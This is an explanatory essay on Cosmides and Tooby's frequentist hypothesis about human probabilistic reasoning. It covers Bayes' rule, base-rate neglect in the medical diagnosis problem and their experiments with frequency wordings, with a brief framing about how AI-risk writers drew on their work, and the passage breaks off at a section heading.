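# Cosmides and Tooby's frequentist hypothesis and its selective use in writing on AI risk

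## Two views of human judgment and two meanings of probability

The frequentist hypothesis holds that some of the mental mechanisms people use to reason under uncertainty take frequencies as input ("5 of the last 20"), give frequencies as output, and obey rules of probability in between. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, named the hypothesis and defended it on evolutionary grounds in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?* (1996). They built on the work of the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and argued against the most influential school in the study of judgment, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had begun in Jerusalem a quarter of a century earlier.

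The hypothesis has an odd place in writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some of the best-known authors in that field learned from Cosmides and Tooby how to think about the goals that evolution produces, but took their view of human reasoning mainly from Kahneman and Tversky.

### The heuristics and biases programme

In the early nineteenth century Laplace called probability theory "only good sense reduced to calculus". According to Cosmides and Tooby, when the theory clashed with the intuitions of reasonable people, mathematicians changed the theory. By the 1970s psychologists took the same kind of clash as evidence against the intuitions. Ward Edwards and others still held a moderate view, that people revise their opinions in the right direction when they get new evidence, but too little, so that man is a "conservative Bayesian". Kahneman and Tversky rejected even this view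 in *Subjective Probability* (1972).

One of their experiments shows why. It asked people to consider two large decks of cards. In the first, two thirds of the cards bear an X and one third an O; the second has the opposite proportions. Someone picks a deck at random and draws a handful of cards from it, and people had to judge how likely it was that the cards came from the mostly-X deck. The correct odds depend only on how many more Xs than Os turn up, and with these decks they double for each extra X. Five Xs and one O, a surplus of 4, give odds of 16 to 1. Forty Xs and twenty Os, a surplus of 20, give odds of about a million to 1. Yet the group that saw five and one was more confident than the group that saw forty and twenty. People judged by the proportion of Xs in the sample and ignored its size, so their answers did not even rise and fall with the correct odds. Kahneman and Tversky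 concluded that, in weighing evidence, man is not a conservative Bayesian but "not Bayesian at all".

On this account, people instead use heuristics, or mental shortcuts. People who rely on representativeness judge an event likely if it resembles the population or process it comes from, and those who rely on availability judge it likely if examples come easily to mind. The research that followed, known as the heuristics and biases programme, attributed many errors to such shortcuts, and the shortcuts to the mind's limited capacity (the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, which is Cosmides and Tooby's own, compares this picture of the mind to a computer with a tiny RAM). Kahneman and Tversky thought that people probably adopt heuristics because they often work, but claimed that heuristics differ from the laws of chance and cause systematic errors that are hard to remove.

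### Bayes' rule and the medical diagnosis problem

To say that someone is or is not Bayesian, one needs the rule. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some data D have come in:

P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) / P(D)

where P(D) = P(H) × P(D|H) + P(not-H) × P(D|not-H).

The vertical bar means "given". P(H), the prior probability, is the probability of H before seeing the data, and P(D|H) is the probability of seeing such data if H is true.

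The recurring example in this dispute is the medical diagnosis problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of healthy people test positive. Suppose also that every ill person tests positive. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease?

With the formula, H is "this person is ill" and D is "this person tests positive". The prior is 0.001, the probability of a positive result in an ill person is 1, and in a healthy person it is 0.05. So

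P(ill|positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 / 0.05095,

which is about 0.02, or 2%.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. So about 51 people test positive, and one of them is ill, which is about 2%. The two calculations are the same, because multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000 turns the formula into the count. But most readers will find the count much easier to follow.

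Doctors do badly on the first version. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues put the question to faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School. Cosmides and Tooby report that only 18% answered 2%, while 45% answered 95%. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) asked the question again in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*. Of their 61 respondents, 14 gave the right answer and 27 said 95%. Greenspun (2015), in a blog post on the paper, saw no improvement in thirty years. Seniority did not help much, since only six of 25 attending physicians got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The sample was small and came from one hospital, but the proportions are close to the old ones.

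People who answer 95% probably subtract the test's 5% error rate from 100%. But the 5% is the share of healthy people who test positive, and the answer depends on the share of people with positive results who are healthy, which here is about 98%. An answer of 95% would be about right if half the population had the disease, because there would then be 500 true positives for every 25 false ones. People who give that answer for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 are reasoning as if the ill and the healthy were equally common.

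Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. The base rate is how common something is in a population, and people neglect it when they give it too little weight in judging an individual case. When a problem also states the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, clinicians often mistake that figure for the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* recounts this related error from earlier studies.

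Cosmides and Tooby point out that the answer of 2% rests on three assumptions: that the test catches every ill person (the original wording left this out), that the base rate in the population is the right prior, and that the person tested is a random draw from that population. Dropping the first assumption does not help justify 95%, since a test that missed some ill people would push the answer below 2%. The other two matter more, because doctors mostly test people they already suspect of being ill. *Reasoning and Natural Selection*, a 1991 encyclopedia article by Cosmides and Tooby, uses this point to defend the people who got such problems "wrong". A physician who imagines an ordinary patient, sent for the test for a reason, is right to start from a prior far above 1 in 1,000. But that prior has to be close to one half to reach 95%, and the question includes the instruction to assume no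 knowledge of symptoms. The defence probably applies to some of the respondents, but it is hard to believe that it applies to nearly half of them, all of whom gave the same number.

### Degree of belief and frequency

So far "probability" has stood for two different things. On the subjective reading, it is a degree of belief, or how confident a person is that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the classic way of measuring this, by betting. Suppose a bet pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow. If 30 cents is the price at which you would either buy or sell that bet, your degree of belief in rain is 0.3. On the frequency reading, probability is the proportion of cases in some set, called the reference class, in which something happens.

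The two meanings of probability differ in whether they apply to single events. A degree of belief can apply to any event, including whether a particular patient, Mrs. X, will get breast cancer next year, but a frequency applies only to a class of cases. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate this with an example adapted from the mathematician Richard von Mises. Suppose 4% of women between 35 and 50 get breast cancer in a year, along with 11% of women between 45 and 90, and 22% of women between 45 and 90 whose mothers had it. Mrs. X is 49 and her mother had breast cancer, so she belongs to all three classes, and none of the three figures is uniquely hers. Narrowing the class to fit her better makes it smaller and the frequency less reliable, until the class contains only Mrs. X and the word "frequency" no longer means anything. Von Mises thought it was meaningless to talk about the probability of one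 person's death.

A doctor who holds this view can still decide whether to treat Mrs. X. Suppose that 80% of women who test positive have cancer, and that leaving cancer untreated is very harmful but treating a healthy woman is not. Then treating everyone who tests positive is the better policy, and the doctor can apply it to Mrs. X without assigning a probability to her individual case.

Both meanings of probability have problems. For a strict frequentist who counts only actual cases, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. Under the subjectivist view, people with different priors can disagree after seeing the same data. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate this with their own hypothesis. Suppose one reader gives it a prior of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, and the experiments produce a result that has a probability of 0.7 if the hypothesis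 is true and 0.3 if it is false. Although both readers correctly apply Bayes' rule, the first ends up at 0.37 and the second at 0.78.

They also conclude from this that neglecting a base rate can be consistent with Bayes' rule, because the rule does not specify where a prior comes from. If a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was blue, the share of blue cabs in the city is one possible prior, but someone who knows that small cab companies hire worse drivers might reasonably choose another. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) acknowledged that, outside random sampling, probability theory only constrains how probabilities relate to one another. The objection is strong against the cab problem but much weaker against the medical one, which includes hardly any other information on which to base a prior.

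Bayes' rule is common to both camps. It follows from the definition of conditional probability and a few axioms: probabilities are never negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. P(H|D) is defined as P(H and D) divided by P(D). Writing P(H and D) as P(H) × P(D|H) gives Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) / P(D), which therefore holds for anything that satisfies the axioms.

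Proportions in a finite group satisfy the rules of probability by simple counting. Degrees of belief satisfy them if the believer is consistent, and the usual argument for this is about bets. Someone might be 40% sure that it will rain but not snow, 40% sure that it will snow but not rain, and yet only 60% sure that exactly one of the two will happen. If each bet pays $1, a bettor can sell this person the two separate bets for 40 cents each and buy the combined bet from them for 60 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, and the bettor keeps 20 cents.

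One can pose the medical problem as a question about a degree of belief ("How confident should I be that this patient is ill?") or about a frequency ("How many of the people who test positive are ill?"). The rule gives 2% for the first question and 1 in 51 for the second.

Cosmides and Tooby write "bayesian" with a small b to distinguish two senses of the word. Among philosophers and statisticians, a Bayesian holds that probability is degree of belief. Psychologists who ask whether people reason in a bayesian way want to know only whether their answers agree with Bayes' rule. A student who gets the right answer by multiplying decimals counts as bayesian in this sense, and so does one who gets it by drawing 51 dots and circling one. Cosmides and Tooby acknowledge that, with this standard, most of the experiments cannot show how people arrived at their answers. But it allows a mind to take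 in information as frequencies and give bayesian answers without contradiction.

### Reasoning as an adaptation

Cosmides and Tooby base their expectation of such a mind on evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. An adaptation is a feature that evolved by selection because it helped an organism's ancestors reproduce. Some adaptations are routines for handling information. For example, a herring gull chick pecks at the red dot on its mother's beak, which makes her bring up food. If either bird fails to respond, the chick starves and can't pass on a heritable fault in the routine. Cosmides and Tooby use the gull to illustrate the kind of routine they are looking for in people.

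The relevant environment for such a routine is the ancestral one, the set of recurring conditions under which selection shaped it. For most human traits, these were the conditions in which small bands of foragers lived. Foragers could remember how many of the last ten days had been rainy, but nobody gave them probabilities such as a 60% chance of rain.

Gigerenzer, who led a research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, had already proposed that the mind is an intuitive statistician of the frequentist school. Cosmides and Tooby gave evolutionary reasons for this view and tested it, finding that most of their students solved the medical diagnosis problem when its figures were given as counts. They wrote that most of the older research had asked for the probability of a single event, a question that would be hard for a frequentist mechanism to interpret.

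That complaint does not fit all of the 1972 paper. One of its first questions described a survey of families with six children, 72 of which had had girls and boys in the order G B G B B G. Respondents estimated how many had had them in the order B G B B B B. The two orders are about equally likely, but 75 of 92 respondents thought the second was rarer, and the median estimate was 30. They made this error even though both the question and the answer were counts. Cosmides and Tooby claimed only that some mechanisms work on frequencies, so one such result does not refute them, but it does show that using counts does not prevent every error.

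The AI risk writers discussed here argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They are chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues around LessWrong, the web forum on reasoning and AI that he founded, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley non-profit that he co-founded. Cosmides and Tooby offered an account of evolved goals and an account of evolved reasoning, and these writers had reason to care about both. If evolution gives organisms mechanisms to run rather than the aim of reproducing, that may be a clue to what other optimising processes will produce. And people judging an unprecedented danger need to know how far to trust their own judgment. The writers relied much more on the account of goals than on the account of reasoning. Did they have good grounds for doing so?

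## Why evolution might produce a mind that counts

Before they ran any experiments, Cosmides and Tooby had to make it plausible that a human brain could follow Bayes' rule and that a brain that did so would work with counts.

### Mental limitations

Kahneman and Tversky traced heuristics to the mind's limited capacity, and they credited Herbert Simon with helping to inspire the idea. Simon had argued in the 1950s that a mind with limited capacity will settle for methods that work well enough. Other psychologists put the idea in evolutionary terms. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein wrote in 1976 that humans had never had the opportunity to evolve an intellect that could deal with uncertainty. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet quote the passage in *Rethinking Rationality*.

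Cosmides and Tooby reply that Bayes' rule is not demanding. A pocket calculator can apply it with a line or two of code, and the human visual system does vastly more complex work. Vision relies on rough cues because the light that reaches the eye does not settle the size, shape and colour of the objects it came from, and no exact method could replace those cues. For judging probabilities, by contrast, probability theory provides a method that is both exact and simple.

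Calling a problem "complex" doesn't help either, unless we specify the machine that has to solve it. Cosmides and Tooby borrow an example from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, in which a computer easily recalls a 20-digit number but has trouble remembering the gist of Little Red Riding Hood, while a person finds the number hard and the gist easy. Evolution does work under constraints. For example, nerve fibres leave the human retina from the front, which causes a blind spot where they bundle together. But nobody had identified such a constraint that would keep brains from doing statistics.

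Animals with much smaller brains than ours seem to learn probabilities. *Individuation, Counting, and Statistical Inference* (Brase, Cosmides and Tooby, 1998) points out that during the two decades when psychologists were collecting human errors, biologists were finding that bumblebees forage like good statisticians. Even a dog that learns to salivate at a tone has picked up a conditional probability. The dog learns only if P(meat|tone) is greater than P(meat|no tone), so if meat arrives just as often without the tone, the tone has no effect. John Staddon, who studies animal learning, has argued that the basic learning mechanisms of animals from sea snails to humans can be described as Bayesian inference. *Ending the Rationality Wars* reports that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker (1997) find it implausible that humans evolved with no "instinct for probability".

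This refutes the claim that the arithmetic is too hard, but the main difficulty is deciding whether and how to apply a statistical rule. Cosmides and Tooby acknowledge that this can be complicated even when the rule itself is simple. A calculator gives 2% for the medical diagnosis problem only after someone has worked out that the 5% applies to healthy people and that the 1 in 1,000 is the prior. Many of the doctors went wrong at this step.

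The animal evidence also suggests that statistical abilities are specialised. Rats learn to connect a taste with later nausea, or a light with a shock, but they do not learn to avoid a food that comes with shocks or a light that comes with nausea. A female digger wasp stocks several burrows with paralysed insects for her larvae and adjusts her deliveries to what each burrow contains, but she checks the contents only in the morning. If an experimenter changes them later in the day, she carries on as before. An insect may therefore be very good at statistics in one task and unable to apply the skill to anything else. Cosmides and Tooby claimed only to have shown that the usual arguments against such mechanisms in humans were weak.

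### What a forager could observe

Cosmides and Tooby argue that selection can only build a mechanism to use information that was regularly available while the mechanism was evolving. Human colour vision, for example, corrects for natural changes in daylight, so grass looks green at both noon and sunset even though the light it reflects is very different. The correction fails in a car park under sodium lamps, which our ancestors never saw. So to guess how a mind would handle uncertainty, one should ask what information about uncertainty ancestral people had.

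Ancestral hunters could notice that 5 of their last 20 hunts in the north canyon had succeeded, but no sense organ could detect that today's hunt had a 0.25 chance of success. They could observe only whether it succeeded or failed. They couldn't look the probability up either, since they had only their own experience and that of the handful of people they lived with. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that if humans have adaptations for this kind of reasoning, those adaptations should take frequencies as input.

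A mechanism like this could work very well and still fail a psychologist's test. Similarly, a working calculator built for decimal numbers will read the binary number "10" as ten instead of two and get the sum wrong.

Brase and colleagues add an argument from the psychologist Gernot Kleiter about natural sampling, his term for counting things as you encounter them. Suppose you are walking through a forest and want to know how often a tree with red fruit is an apple tree. You have passed 12 apple trees, 9 of them with red fruit, and 24 other trees, 4 of them with red fruit. So 9 of the 13 trees with red fruit were apple trees, or 69%. Bayes' rule gives the same result, but to use it you would need the share of all trees that are apple trees (12 of 36), the share of apple trees with red fruit (9 of 12) and the share of other trees with red fruit (4 of 24). If you have the counts, you need only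 the 9 and the 4, and can ignore the base rate.

That stops being true when someone fixes the sample sizes in advance. A botanist who examines 12 apple trees and 12 other trees should expect to find red fruit on 9 of the apple trees and 2 of the others. Apple trees would then make up 9 of the 11 trees with red fruit, or 82%, which is too high for this forest because it has twice as many other trees as apple trees. The botanist has to correct for the base rate. The medical diagnosis problem has the same structure, since you can't tell from a false positive rate of 5% how many healthy people there are. Kleiter suggested that people tend to ignore base rates because they are well adapted to natural sampling, where ignoring them does no harm. Brase and colleagues cite an experiment by Christensen-Szalanski and Beach that is consistent with this suggestion. People solved a diagnosis problem when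 they saw the hits and false alarms case by case, but not when they saw only the base rate that way and received the rest as a percentage.

### Why keep the counts?

Cosmides and Tooby give three reasons why a well-designed mind would remember counts, such as a hunter's 5 successes in 20 hunts, instead of converting them to 0.25 and forgetting them.

A hunter who remembers only a success rate of 0.25, rather than 5 successes in 20 hunts, loses the sample size. The hunter then can't tell how reliable the rate is, since it could come from 4 hunts or from 400. It is also harder to update the rate after another failure. A hunter who remembers the counts can change 5 of 20 to 5 of 21, but one who remembers only 0.25 doesn't know whether to lower it to 0.20, as 4 hunts would require, or to about 0.249, as 400 would.

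The last reason is that people can regroup cases when their needs change. Suppose a band has hunted in the canyon 100 times, and the last 20 hunts were in summer. Now it is winter and the animals have moved, so last winter's hunts may be a better guide than the most recent ones. Or the band has grown and needs large animals, so hunts that brought in small game should no longer count as successes. People who remember the hunts can count them again to suit either change.

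These are good reasons to keep information, but not to store it as counts in particular. "0.25, from 20 hunts" contains the same information as "5 of 20" and can be updated just as exactly. A count alone does not allow regrouping, because "5 of 20" does not specify which hunts were in winter. Brase and colleagues recognise that regrouping works best with a detailed memory of individual episodes. They suggest that the availability heuristic, which Kahneman and Tversky saw as a source of error, may be the procedure that searches this memory. But a mind that remembers each hunt could produce either a count or a percentage when it needed one.

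Amitani (2008), in *The Frequency Hypothesis and Evolutionary Arguments*, came to a similar conclusion about Gigerenzer's version of the argument, finding reasons to believe that using frequencies was no more adaptive than using percentages. Amitani also found that the evolutionary argument fits poorly with Gigerenzer's own history of the idea of probability.

### The predictions and the level of the claim

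Cosmides and Tooby drew four predictions from their hypothesis:

1. People will reason differently when a question asks for a frequency than when it asks for the probability of a single event.
2. They will do better on frequency versions of a problem.
3. The more a problem leads them to represent it in frequencies, the better they will do.
4. In the strong version, their answers to frequency problems will satisfy some of the constraints of a calculus of probability, such as Bayes' rule.

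The first three predictions would also follow if counts were simply easier to understand. The fourth is bolder because it contradicts Kahneman and Tversky's conclusion that people are "not Bayesian at all". Cosmides and Tooby reported that their experiments confirmed all four. But even the fourth is about how well people perform, so confirming it doesn't show whether an adaptation for frequencies is the reason they perform well.

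Cosmides and Tooby used a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to make clear what kind of mechanism they had in mind. Marr held that any information-processing device has to be understood at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why that suits its task. The middle level is how it represents its input and output, and the algorithm that turns one into the other. The bottom level is the physical hardware. The same program can run on different hardware. In their 1991 article, Cosmides and Tooby gave the example of a silicon robot that pecked at a red dot whenever it detected one, which would have the same program as the herring gull chick.

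Bayes' rule belongs to the top level, since it specifies which answer goes with which data but not how to compute it. The frequentist hypothesis belongs to the middle level and covers only the representations. Cosmides and Tooby made no strong claim about the algorithm. The mind may multiply and divide as in the formula, but only with frequencies, or it may do no arithmetic beyond counting. Someone who pictures the 1,000 people in the medical problem only has to sort them into groups and count them. The side calculations of students who solved the problem suggested that they did this.

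Cosmides and Tooby suggested that the part of the algorithm that keeps track of groups may be the same machinery people use for deductive puzzles about overlapping categories, and that it may need to represent discrete individuals to work. This brings them close to the nested-sets account, the rival view that counts help because they show which group lies inside which. Amitani (2015), in *The natural frequency hypothesis and evolutionary arguments*, argues that this rival account removes the need for any mechanism tuned to frequencies. *There is no evidentiary silver bullet for the frequency adaptation hypothesis* (2003), a brief report, also describes the division between the two views as thin. It concludes that evidence of good design mostly cannot distinguish an adaptation for frequencies from a format that is easy to use for other reasons, and that only several kinds of evidence together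 could be persuasive.

Cosmides and Tooby also limited the claim. They applied it only to some mechanisms, thought it likely that others do not work on frequencies, and took no side on whether scientists should be frequentists or whether single-event probabilities make sense. These limits make the hypothesis more believable but also harder to refute. If people fail a problem that uses frequencies, a defender can always say that a different mechanism handled it. To prevent this, the theory needs to predict when people will and won't count.

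### Inherited assumptions

Counting works only when there are enough cases to count. Few people have seen a snake kill someone, and a person who waited for a good sample before becoming cautious might be killed first. But snakes have been killing people for a very long time, and ancestors who were wary of them presumably left more descendants. Cosmides and Tooby argue that selection can therefore "observe" frequencies that no individual could. On their account, people are born with a "crib sheet" of hints, and sometimes answers, about problems that recurred throughout human evolution.

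They cite a 1965 study in which Maurer asked Chicago schoolchildren what there was to be afraid of. Almost all the five- and six-year-olds mentioned wild animals, most often snakes, lions and tigers, rather than the things adults had taught them to be careful about. This is weak evidence by itself, since lions and tigers are common in picture books.

Pregnancy sickness may be a better example. The biologist Margie Profet hypothesized that nausea and food aversions in the first three months protect against plant toxins that can cause miscarriage. A woman could hardly discover this connection from her own experience, so if the hypothesis is right, her body responds to a statistical relationship she has never observed.

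Other inherited assumptions concern how the world works in general. Suppose you are looking for your dog and think it is probably under the bed, where it has often been. Then you remember that you sold the bed frame and the mattress is flat on the floor. You drop the idea at once because two solid objects cannot be in the same place, even though you have learned no new frequency. Cosmides and Tooby think this constraint is built into the mechanisms people use to reason about objects.

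A mechanism with built-in assumptions about the world may break the textbook rules and still be a good guide, because it uses information that the textbook problem leaves out. This holds only while the world resembles the one in which the mechanism evolved.

A mind should rely on counting where conditions change too fast for natural selection to track and where a person meets many cases in a lifetime. For foragers, this meant the movements of game, the location of plant foods and the weather. Fashions in first names are a modern equivalent. People guess quite accurately whether someone named Ruth or Jason is over or under 40, although nobody has taught them the figures. Some mechanisms may start from an inherited prior and revise it with experience. Neither inheritance nor experience provides a basis for judging an event without precedent.

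Brase and colleagues narrowed the claim further, arguing that a forager would have had reason to count whole objects and events, such as apples, rather than the sides of leaves. They tested this with a puzzle about three cards, one black on both sides, one white on both sides and one with a side of each colour. You draw a card at random and it lands with a black side up. The chance that it is the all-black card is two thirds, because two of the three black sides belong to that card, but most people say one half. Only 7% of students got it right in the usual wording. When the question described 30 draws and asked for a frequency, 28% did, still far below the share who solved the medical problem in frequency wording.

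The authors predicted this result because solving the card problem requires counting sides. The comparison is imperfect, since the medical problem supplies the rates and the card problem leaves people to work them out. But in other experiments in the same paper, performance depended on whether people had to count natural units such as whole objects. This evidence is more useful than another demonstration that counts help people reason, because the prediction came from a theory about what people evolved to count.

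### Printed numbers and single mushrooms

Cosmides and Tooby's students read about frequencies rather than observing them. For example, they were told that 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive. Ancestral people had no printed numbers, and the languages of many small foraging societies have few number words. If a mind cannot evolve to read single-event probabilities because nobody encountered them, it should not be able to evolve to read written frequencies either.

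Cosmides and Tooby raise this problem themselves. They answer that the evolved machinery surely does not take sentences as input. People learn number words and some arithmetic from culture and schooling, and use them to translate a sentence into a form the machinery can use. Most of the students had never learned Bayes' rule, and the few who tried to use the formula did badly, so Cosmides and Tooby infer that something untaught must have supplied the rest.

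This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument. If people can translate a printed count, perhaps they can translate a printed percentage too, since 5% means 5 out of every 100. Brase and colleagues admit in a footnote that evolved mechanisms sometimes process data in a format that did not exist during a species' evolution, as a by-product of their design. The ancestral environment alone therefore does not determine which printed wording people will find easy. One also has to assume, plausibly, that modern readers can turn "50 out of every 1,000" into an imagined crowd more easily than "5%".

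Schulz (2011), in *Gigerenzer's evolutionary arguments against rational choice theory*, objects that we lack the historical information to check the premises of Gigerenzer's evolutionary case for simple heuristics. The argument about frequencies is less vulnerable to this objection, because we know without fossil evidence that foragers did not receive percentages. But it also requires that people who kept counts did better than people who kept something vaguer, such as a general sense of how good the canyon had been lately, and we have no record of that. Samuels and colleagues called the evolutionary psychologists' arguments and experiments "tantalizing" but hardly conclusive.

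Another objection is that ancestral people did ask about single cases. A forager holding a mushroom wants to know whether that mushroom is poisonous, and she cares how often mushrooms are poisonous only because it helps her answer that question. Brase and colleagues answer this objection with the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella today, which one can do by remembering how often it rained on similar days. Cosmides and Tooby's example of a tree that might hide a predator works like the decision to treat Mrs. X. Even if 95 of 100 such trees have been safe, a detour is worthwhile because it uses only a few calories and a mistake would be fatal. The forager can throw the mushroom away for the same reason, without estimating the probability that it is poisonous.

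The evolutionary argument explains well why people would take in information as frequencies, since what a forager knows about one mushroom comes from other mushrooms. It explains less well why they would do better when the answer is also a frequency. The hypothesis holds that people struggle with the chance of a single event because they have no mechanism designed to produce it, but foragers had to judge the present case from past ones every day. Cosmides and Tooby themselves write that a frequency can "easily produce a subjective degree of confidence" that today's hunt will succeed. If it is that easy, people who have the counts should have little trouble with a question about one patient. Yet in the 1996 experiments the form of the answer mattered slightly more than the form of the information, so the evolutionary argument is weaker for the larger effect. One possible reply is that a hunter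 needs only enough confidence to act, while the experimenters wanted an exact percentage, and people may lose accuracy when they convert their confidence into a number.

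## The medical diagnosis experiments

Only 18% of the Harvard doctors and students had solved the medical diagnosis problem, and Tversky and Kahneman cited this result as evidence that even highly educated people overlook base rates in fairly simple problems. Cosmides and Tooby chose the same problem to argue against this conclusion. If doctors fail because the human mind has no machinery for such reasoning, rewording the problem should not help undergraduates, most of whom have studied little or no statistics. But if the machinery exists and needs frequencies, stating the problem in frequencies should let many undergraduates solve what most of the Harvard group got wrong.

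Cosmides and Tooby ran eight experiments on 425 Stanford students, in 17 groups of 25. The students were paid volunteers with an average age of just under 20. Each received a booklet with a page of instructions and one version of the problem, and could take as long as they wanted. Most finished in under ten minutes.

### Rewriting the problem as counts

One group received the original Harvard wording and did about as badly as the doctors. Three of the 25 students (12%) answered 2%, and 56% answered 95%. Another 12% answered 0.1%, the base rate.

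Another group received a longer version with counts. In it, 1 out of every 1,000 Americans has disease X, everyone with the disease tests positive, and 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people also test positive. The students had to imagine a random sample of 1,000 Americans, picked by a lottery whose organisers knew nothing about anyone's health. The final question was "How many people who test positive for the disease will actually have the disease?", and the students answered by filling in the blanks in "___ out of ___". This time 56% gave the right answer and only one student said 95%.

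The most common mistake was now the reverse of base-rate neglect. Seven students (28%) answered 1 in 1,000, as if the positive test made no difference. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that such students misread the question as "How many people test positive *and* have the disease?", for which 1 in 1,000 is correct.

To check whether students understood the figures, Cosmides and Tooby gave a third group four extra questions before the main one: how many of the 1,000 people would have the disease, how many would have it and test positive, how many would be healthy and test positive, and how many would test positive overall. In this group, 76% got the final answer right. The two students who still answered 1 in 1,000 had understood the figures, which fits the idea that they misread the last question. Two others had reasoned correctly but from the wrong base rate.

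Both of these versions gave percentages in brackets after the counts. When Cosmides and Tooby took the percentages out, 72% of students solved the problem, with or without the four extra questions. In a repeat without the extra questions, 80% solved the version with counts alone and 64% solved the version with counts and percentages. Combining the two runs gives 76% against 60%. One possible explanation for why adding correct percentages would make the problem harder, they suggest, is that people who see percentages are tempted to plug numbers into a formula from school without picturing a group of people. They also note that in everyday speech a percentage often expresses confidence, as in "I'm 90% sure the party is today".

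The way students rounded their numbers gives some idea of how they pictured the problem. Five per cent of 999 healthy people is 49.95, which someone thinking in whole people might round down to 49. Among students who answered the four extra questions, nine of the 25 who had seen only counts rounded down, compared with one of the 25 who had also seen percentages. Most of the paper's results measure how often students were right, so the rounding is more direct evidence that the wording changed how they thought about the problem.

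Students scored highest on a version that made them draw the cases. They received a page with 100 squares, each representing one American, and had to circle the squares of people with the disease and fill in the squares of people who tested positive. Because 1,000 squares would not fit on the page, Cosmides and Tooby changed the base rate to 1 in 100, with 5 false positives out of every 100 healthy people. A student who follows the instructions circles one square, fills it in, and then fills in four or five others, depending on how they round 5% of 99. The correct answer is therefore 1 out of 5 or 1 out of 6, and 92% of students got it right. Another group saw the same grid with the squares already marked, and 76% of them were right, no better than the students who had only read the counts.

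Cosmides and Tooby call the drawing version the most "ecologically valid" because it makes people represent the information as separate individuals they can count. It also makes people sort those individuals into the groups that the answer requires. Cosmides and Tooby acknowledge that the rest is trivial after that. So the 92% is good evidence that students can turn a few sentences into groups of people, but it doesn't show whether the counts or the sorting helped them.

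### What students thought a "false positive rate" was

The version with counts differed from the Harvard wording in six ways. It gave the figures as counts and asked for the answer as a count, which are the two changes the frequentist hypothesis is about. It also gave the students a definite number of people to imagine. Finally, the students learned that the test catches every ill person, what a false positive is, and that the people tested were a random sample. Any of these last three pieces of information could have helped them for reasons unrelated to frequencies.

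Cosmides and Tooby therefore wrote a clarified version that kept the percentages. It explained that everyone with the disease tests positive, as do "5% of all people who are perfectly healthy", and it ended with the original question about the chance that one person is ill. Nine of 25 students (36%) solved it, three times the rate for the original wording but less than half the rate for the versions with counts alone.

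Seven of those nine students wrote calculations on the page without being asked, and all seven converted the percentages into counts. One of them wrote "51 positive/1000 total, 1 real/51 pos". Two of the three students who solved the original Harvard wording also converted the percentages into counts. The only student in the clarified group who seems to have tried Bayes' formula got 99.905%.

This shows that successful students choose to count without any prompting, but not that counting is why they succeeded, because students who think of imagining 1,000 people may just be better at this kind of problem. Cosmides and Tooby do not report how many of the 16 students who failed had also tried to count, which we would need to know to tell whether counting helped. It is also unclear whether the method comes from an evolved mechanism, since people could learn at school to pick a round number and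 work through it. And the seven students had to turn their counts back into a percentage chance for one person, which they did without difficulty.

In the clarified version, the share of students giving the popular answer of 95% fell from 56% to 32%, which offered a clue to why so many people had given it. There were two explanations. One was the defence of the doctors as good Bayesians. People who don't know which disease is involved might set the prior at one half, which leads to 95.2%. The other was that people mistakenly take "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are false, so a rate of 5% would mean that 95% of the people who test positive are ill.

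With a false positive rate of 5%, both explanations predict almost the same answer, so Cosmides and Tooby gave another group the original wording with a rate of 40%. Someone who starts from a prior of one half can imagine 100 ill people, who all test positive, and 100 healthy people, of whom 40 test positive. The chance of illness is then 100 out of 140, or 71%. Someone who misunderstands the term "false positive rate" subtracts 40 from 100 and gets 60%. Sixty percent of the students answered "60%", and only one answered "71%". The correct answer is about 0.25%. One student reached it, and another missed it only because of an arithmetic error.

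This experiment separates two explanations that had been impossible to tell apart, and the result strongly favors one of them. It also changes what the original finding means. A student who believes that 5% of positive results are false already has the answer and doesn't need the base rate, so it is misleading to say that this student neglected it. Cosmides and Tooby say that 95% is the correct answer to the problem as these students understood it. They also cite the physician David Eddy, who found in 1982 that many doctors confuse the two kinds of rate in the same way.

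But the misunderstood term can't be the whole explanation. Seven students answered 95% even in the clarified version, which did not use the words "false positive rate" (an eighth answered 95.2%, which suggests a prior of one half). The seven either misread a plain sentence or subtracted the only percentage on the page from 100. Answers to the version with a 40% rate can't show whether a student had a definite but wrong idea of what the rate means or subtracted because there was nothing else obvious to do.

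The defence may also still apply to some of the doctors, who had more reason than students to doubt that the patient was a random draw. Cosmides and Tooby say they have no way of knowing what the people at Harvard were thinking. They did try adding the lottery paragraph to the clarified percentage version. If students had doubted that the sample was random, this should have led to fewer answers of 95% and more correct ones. The number of students answering 95% fell from eight to four, which could easily be chance, and the number answering correctly did not rise.

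### Changing the figures and the question separately

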